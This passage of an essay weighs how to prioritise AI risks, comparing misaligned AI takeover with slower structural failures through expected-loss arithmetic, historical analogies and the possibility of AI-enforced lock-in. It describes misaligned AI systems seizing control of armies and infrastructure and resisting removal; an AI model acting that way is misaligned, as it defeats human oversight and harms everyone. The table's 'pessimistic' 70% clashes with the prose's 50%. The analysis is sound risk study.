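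Unlike a company, a regulator can bind many developers at once, so it has less reason to treat competition as somebody else's problem. The EU code has no heading for competition, but common rules can still reduce it. If every company has to do the same tests, none gains an advantage by skipping them. Common tests would do little, however, about a race in which every company passes them and keeps accelerating.

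A division of labour also works only if governments take on the risks that companies leave to them. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Building on them is useful where companies have worked out how to test for a danger. But if lawmakers copy the companies' categories as well as their methods, they may leave out those same risks.

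The six catastrophic risks that Chin examined give some idea of how much company safety plans could leave out. Three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control) are the usual basis for leading companies' tests. The others were a gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, which Chin added partly because people increasingly regard them as credible catastrophic threats.

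### Why an omission is not a low estimate

A safety plan depends on how much its author can reduce each danger as well as on how large the danger is. Suppose a company thinks structural pathways account for 10 of the 20 percentage points in the invented estimate, and misaligned takeover for only 5. Its safety team might prevent a tenth of the takeover risk but only a hundredth of the structural risk. Work on takeover would then remove 0.5 points, and work on structural pathways 0.1. The company should concentrate on takeover even though it considers structural pathways twice as dangerous.

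Another company might write the same plan because it thinks takeover accounts for 15 points and structural pathways for almost nothing. Readers can't tell from the plan alone which view a company holds. Shah and colleagues' reasons are more informative, because they called severe harm from mistakes unlikely but gave no such estimate for structural risks. The phrase "a much bigger category" also doesn't mean that structural risks are more probable than misalignment, since a category can contain many different dangers that are each very unlikely.

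## The argument that takeover cannot be undone

A company might also concentrate on misaligned takeover because nobody could reverse it. People could vote out a government that had let wages collapse, or break up a monopoly, but they could hardly remove AI systems that controlled the army, the power grid and the factories and resisted removal. This is the best argument for giving takeover the most weight, because it does not depend on dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse.

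### Why permanence matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made permanence central to the study of the largest risks. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he separated "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which kill their victims or cripple them irreversibly. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable for humanity, though it would be horrible, and terminal for many of the people it persecuted.

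In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why so much depends on recovery. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents every later generation. Most people think the opposite. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least ten million billion future lives. Bostrom therefore proposed that, as a rule of thumb, anyone trying to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

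Permanence also rules out trial and error, which is how people learned to deal with epidemics and car accidents. Bostrom pointed out that nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, agrees that such risks allow "no second chances" and therefore require foresight.

Ord and Bostrom both count other outcomes besides extinction and takeover as permanent losses. Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. He allows that none of the dystopia's inhabitants may want it, for instance if market forces have created a race to the bottom, which would be a structural pathway. Bostrom called slow but irrevocable losses "whimpers", and thought that competition that erodes human values might be impossible to stop once it had begun. Their accounts are therefore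 a reason to prevent any permanent loss, and to put takeover first only if it is more permanent or more likely than the alternatives.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula expresses the argument:

expected permanent loss = probability × (1 − recoverability) × size of the loss

Recoverability is the chance that people can reverse a harm once it has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that takeover has a 5% chance of happening and a 1% chance of being reversed if it happens. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance of a structural failure, in which most people lose their income and political influence even though no AI system disobeys anyone. Either would destroy 100 points of value if it were permanent.

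| Danger | Probability | Recoverability | Expected permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 1% | 4.95 points |
| Structural failure, optimistic view | 25% | 90% | 2.5 points |
| Structural failure, pessimistic view | 25% | 70% | 7.5 points |

On the optimistic view, which puts the chance of recovery at 90%, structural failure is five times as likely as takeover but causes only about half as much expected permanent loss. On the pessimistic view, which puts it at 50%, structural failure causes more. The order flips at about 80%, so two people who agree on how likely each danger is can disagree about which is worse because of a fairly small difference in their estimates of recovery. Someone who thinks 90% and 50% are equally plausible should use the average, 70%, at which structural failure causes the greater expected loss.

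The losses may not be equal, because extinction would probably be worse than a permanent oligarchy under which most people lived tolerably. If the oligarchy destroyed only 40 points of value, its expected permanent loss on the pessimistic view would fall from 7.5 points to 3, and takeover would again rank first.

The formula also leaves out temporary suffering, which matters more the shorter humanity's future is likely to be. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, so a failure that lasted one century would ruin about a quarter of the future. If the chance is 0.1% per century, humanity can expect 999 more, and the same failure would ruin about a thousandth. The argument from permanence therefore works best for people who expect humanity to be very safe once it has survived the arrival of advanced AI.

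### Priority, but not a larger share

Permanence is a good reason to work on takeover before reversible harms, such as most of the disasters that the Delphi experts considered. But it cannot raise takeover's share of existential risk, because that total already counts only permanent losses. In the example, assuming the two dangers don't overlap, takeover makes up 17% of the 30% chance that either happens. On the optimistic view, most structural failures are reversed, which leaves 2.5 percentage points of existential risk from structural failure and 4.95 from takeover. Excluding the reversible cases legitimately raises takeover's share to 66%, but they can be excluded only once. Discounting the 2.5 points by another 90% because structural failures are usually reversible would count the same recoveries twice and raise takeover's share to 95%.

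The same mistake is possible with the earlier invented 20% estimate, which leaves 2 points for everything except takeover and misuse. Those 2 points are supposed to exclude every failure that people would reverse. A defender of the estimate can still say that the number is small because people would reverse nearly all structural failures. That would be a real reason for a takeover-heavy allocation, and it wouldn't depend on the headings. But it is only as good as the researcher's judgement about which failures are recoverable, which readers can't check unless the researcher states it.

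A nearly permanent loss is also hard to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity did escape, it would be odd to call the regime an existential catastrophe, since the loss would not have been permanent. Excluding it would also be odd, because people should try to avoid it for the same reasons they should avoid a permanent one. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. A regime with a 10% chance of escape would count, since entering it would destroy about 90% of the expected value.

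This definition can miss slow failures. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. A structural failure that people have a 70% chance of reversing destroys only 30% of expected value, so it would not count, even though its expected permanent loss in the example is greater than takeover's. A long decline could also be missed if each step is judged separately. Seven setbacks that each destroyed 10% of the remaining value would together destroy more than half of it, but each would be well below the threshold. One definition Greaves considers avoids this problem by comparing the expected value of the future at two dates, which can be far apart.

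### Completed takeovers and unfinished declines

Comparing 1% with 90% recoverability is also a little unfair, because the two figures describe different stages. The takeover in the example has already succeeded, while the structural failure may still be at an early stage. If a structural failure had left every human without any influence, nobody could reverse that either.

A fairer comparison starts both kinds of failure at the point where serious harm has already occurred. Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that misaligned systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would have a 40% chance of going on to disempower humanity permanently, which implies a 60% chance of stopping them. If structural failure is more recoverable, the chance of stopping a society from losing its influence after serious harm should be higher than 60%.

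There are still reasons to expect takeover to be harder to undo. A misaligned system that is seizing power will try to defeat any attempt to stop it, perhaps within days. When workers are becoming unnecessary to the economy, no such system is trying to stop them from changing the law, although the people who profit from replacing them may resist.

### Whether people would respond in time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives the main argument for expecting recovery from a slow loss of influence. By the time a takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond, but a slow loss would give people time to understand what was happening and respond much more effectively than they could today. Capable AI could help them unless it was severely misaligned, and if the loss threatened everyone, everyone would have a strong reason to prevent it. Davidson also expected some correction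 without any new policy, because people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing. Davidson concluded that much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait. Shah and colleagues similarly assume, in defining structural risks, that there is plenty of time to counteract them.

This is a reasonable argument about which problems to work on first. But it assumes that somebody will start the postponed work while it can still succeed. If governments and researchers did nothing about a harm because it could be undone, it would become harder to undo.

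Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would see the problem clearly or still be able to correct it. The economy could grow quickly while people's influence over it shrank, so the usual measures of prosperity would hide the loss. They also think history is a poor guide to whether people could regain that influence. Societies have produced terrible outcomes before, including genocide, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people. A state that ran on AI labour might survive even if it failed to meet those needs.

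People may also need a shock before they act. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord says trial and error works only while people "can still feel the sting of the last error". Experts had predicted a pandemic, but the political will to prepare was hard to sustain once people no longer vividly remembered the last one. A slow loss of influence might never produce a comparable shock, because each step would look like an ordinary business decision.

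The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. An early official inquiry into the motor car, for example, judged that the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow.

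AI's effect on jobs may now be at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma. The evidence about its effect on young workers is mixed, so a government that restricted automation today might prevent little harm and lose large benefits. If it waited until most people had lost their jobs, it would have much better evidence, but it would face richer AI companies and citizens who could no longer strike. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Here that might mean continuing to train people in essential work, so that a country could still reduce its use of AI without shutting down its hospitals.

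The dilemma shows that a slow harm isn't necessarily easy to reverse, because people may lose the means to act about as fast as they gain the evidence. It doesn't show that structural failure is the greater danger, since the dilemma is worse for takeover, where people who wait might be unable to act at all.

### Ozone and fossil fuels

The ozone layer is one of the best examples of recovery from a global harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit these chemicals. Scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040,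 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

Bostrom used the thinning of the ozone layer as an example of an endurable risk, but people could endure it partly because governments acted. A small number of companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, which made it easier to act. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so staying out was costly.

Fossil fuels have been much harder to control. In 1992 governments agreed on a treaty to prevent dangerous climate change, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Nearly every industry depended on these fuels, and the companies that sold them had the money and motive to oppose restrictions. Late action has still helped Britain roughly halve its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 and helped make solar power cheap. But much of the carbon dioxide already in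 the air will stay there for centuries.

Only a few companies make the most advanced AI systems, as was the case with CFCs, but whole economies could come to depend on AI, as they did on fossil fuels. Cheap substitutes helped in both historical cases, but the obvious substitute for AI labour is human labour, which companies would have abandoned because it cost more. Unlike coal, AI could also help its owners persuade voters or suppress protest, but it could help governments find a fair agreement and monitor it too. The two cases suggest that recoverability depends heavily on how much the alternative costs when people finally decide to act, though they cannot show whether it is closer to 70% or 90%.

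### Regimes that might not end

People have recovered from dictatorships partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and soldiers sometimes refuse to obey. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can do) could remove these limits on how long a regime lasts. The result would be lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

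As *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) explains the argument, a government could give AI systems a constitution to enforce. Unlike human officials, these systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload the originals to check that their goals had not changed. A government with no serious rivals might then preserve its rules indefinitely. According to the essay, some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

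A regime that is temporary at first can later become permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, and then gets the AI needed to stay forever. An unplanned oligarchy could become permanent in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance of ending it in each decade. The chance of recovery over a century would be 89%, close to the optimistic view in the table. But if the oligarchs made their position permanent after 20 years, the chance of recovery would be only 36%. With a 25% chance of such an oligarchy, the expected permanent loss would rise from 2.7 points to 16, more than three times the loss from takeover.

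People might not realise that a takeover could not be undone. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises a resistance and reasonably expects to win within their lifetimes. They would wrongly estimate that the harm was highly recoverable.

Lock-in could be bad even under well-meaning rulers. Bostrom argues that people today may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so it is important to preserve humanity's ability to recognise and correct its mistakes.

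The case that lock-in is possible is much stronger than the case that it is likely. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post by a proponent of the idea, describes its author's own earlier treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and unsupported by any in-depth technical report. The author had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the longer *AGI and Lock-in*. That work explains how a regime could preserve its rules, but the regime would first have to become dominant and want to make its rules permanent. It would also need AI that reliably followed its instructions. Without such AI, the systems enforcing its rules might seize power for themselves, which would be a misaligned takeover.

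The possibility of lock-in also affects how people should try to prevent other catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but permanently make the future 5% worse by limiting freedom and diversity. Bostrom's rule of thumb favours this government because it lowers existential risk. But if a free future is worth 100 points, the expected value is 95 points with the government and 99 without it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.
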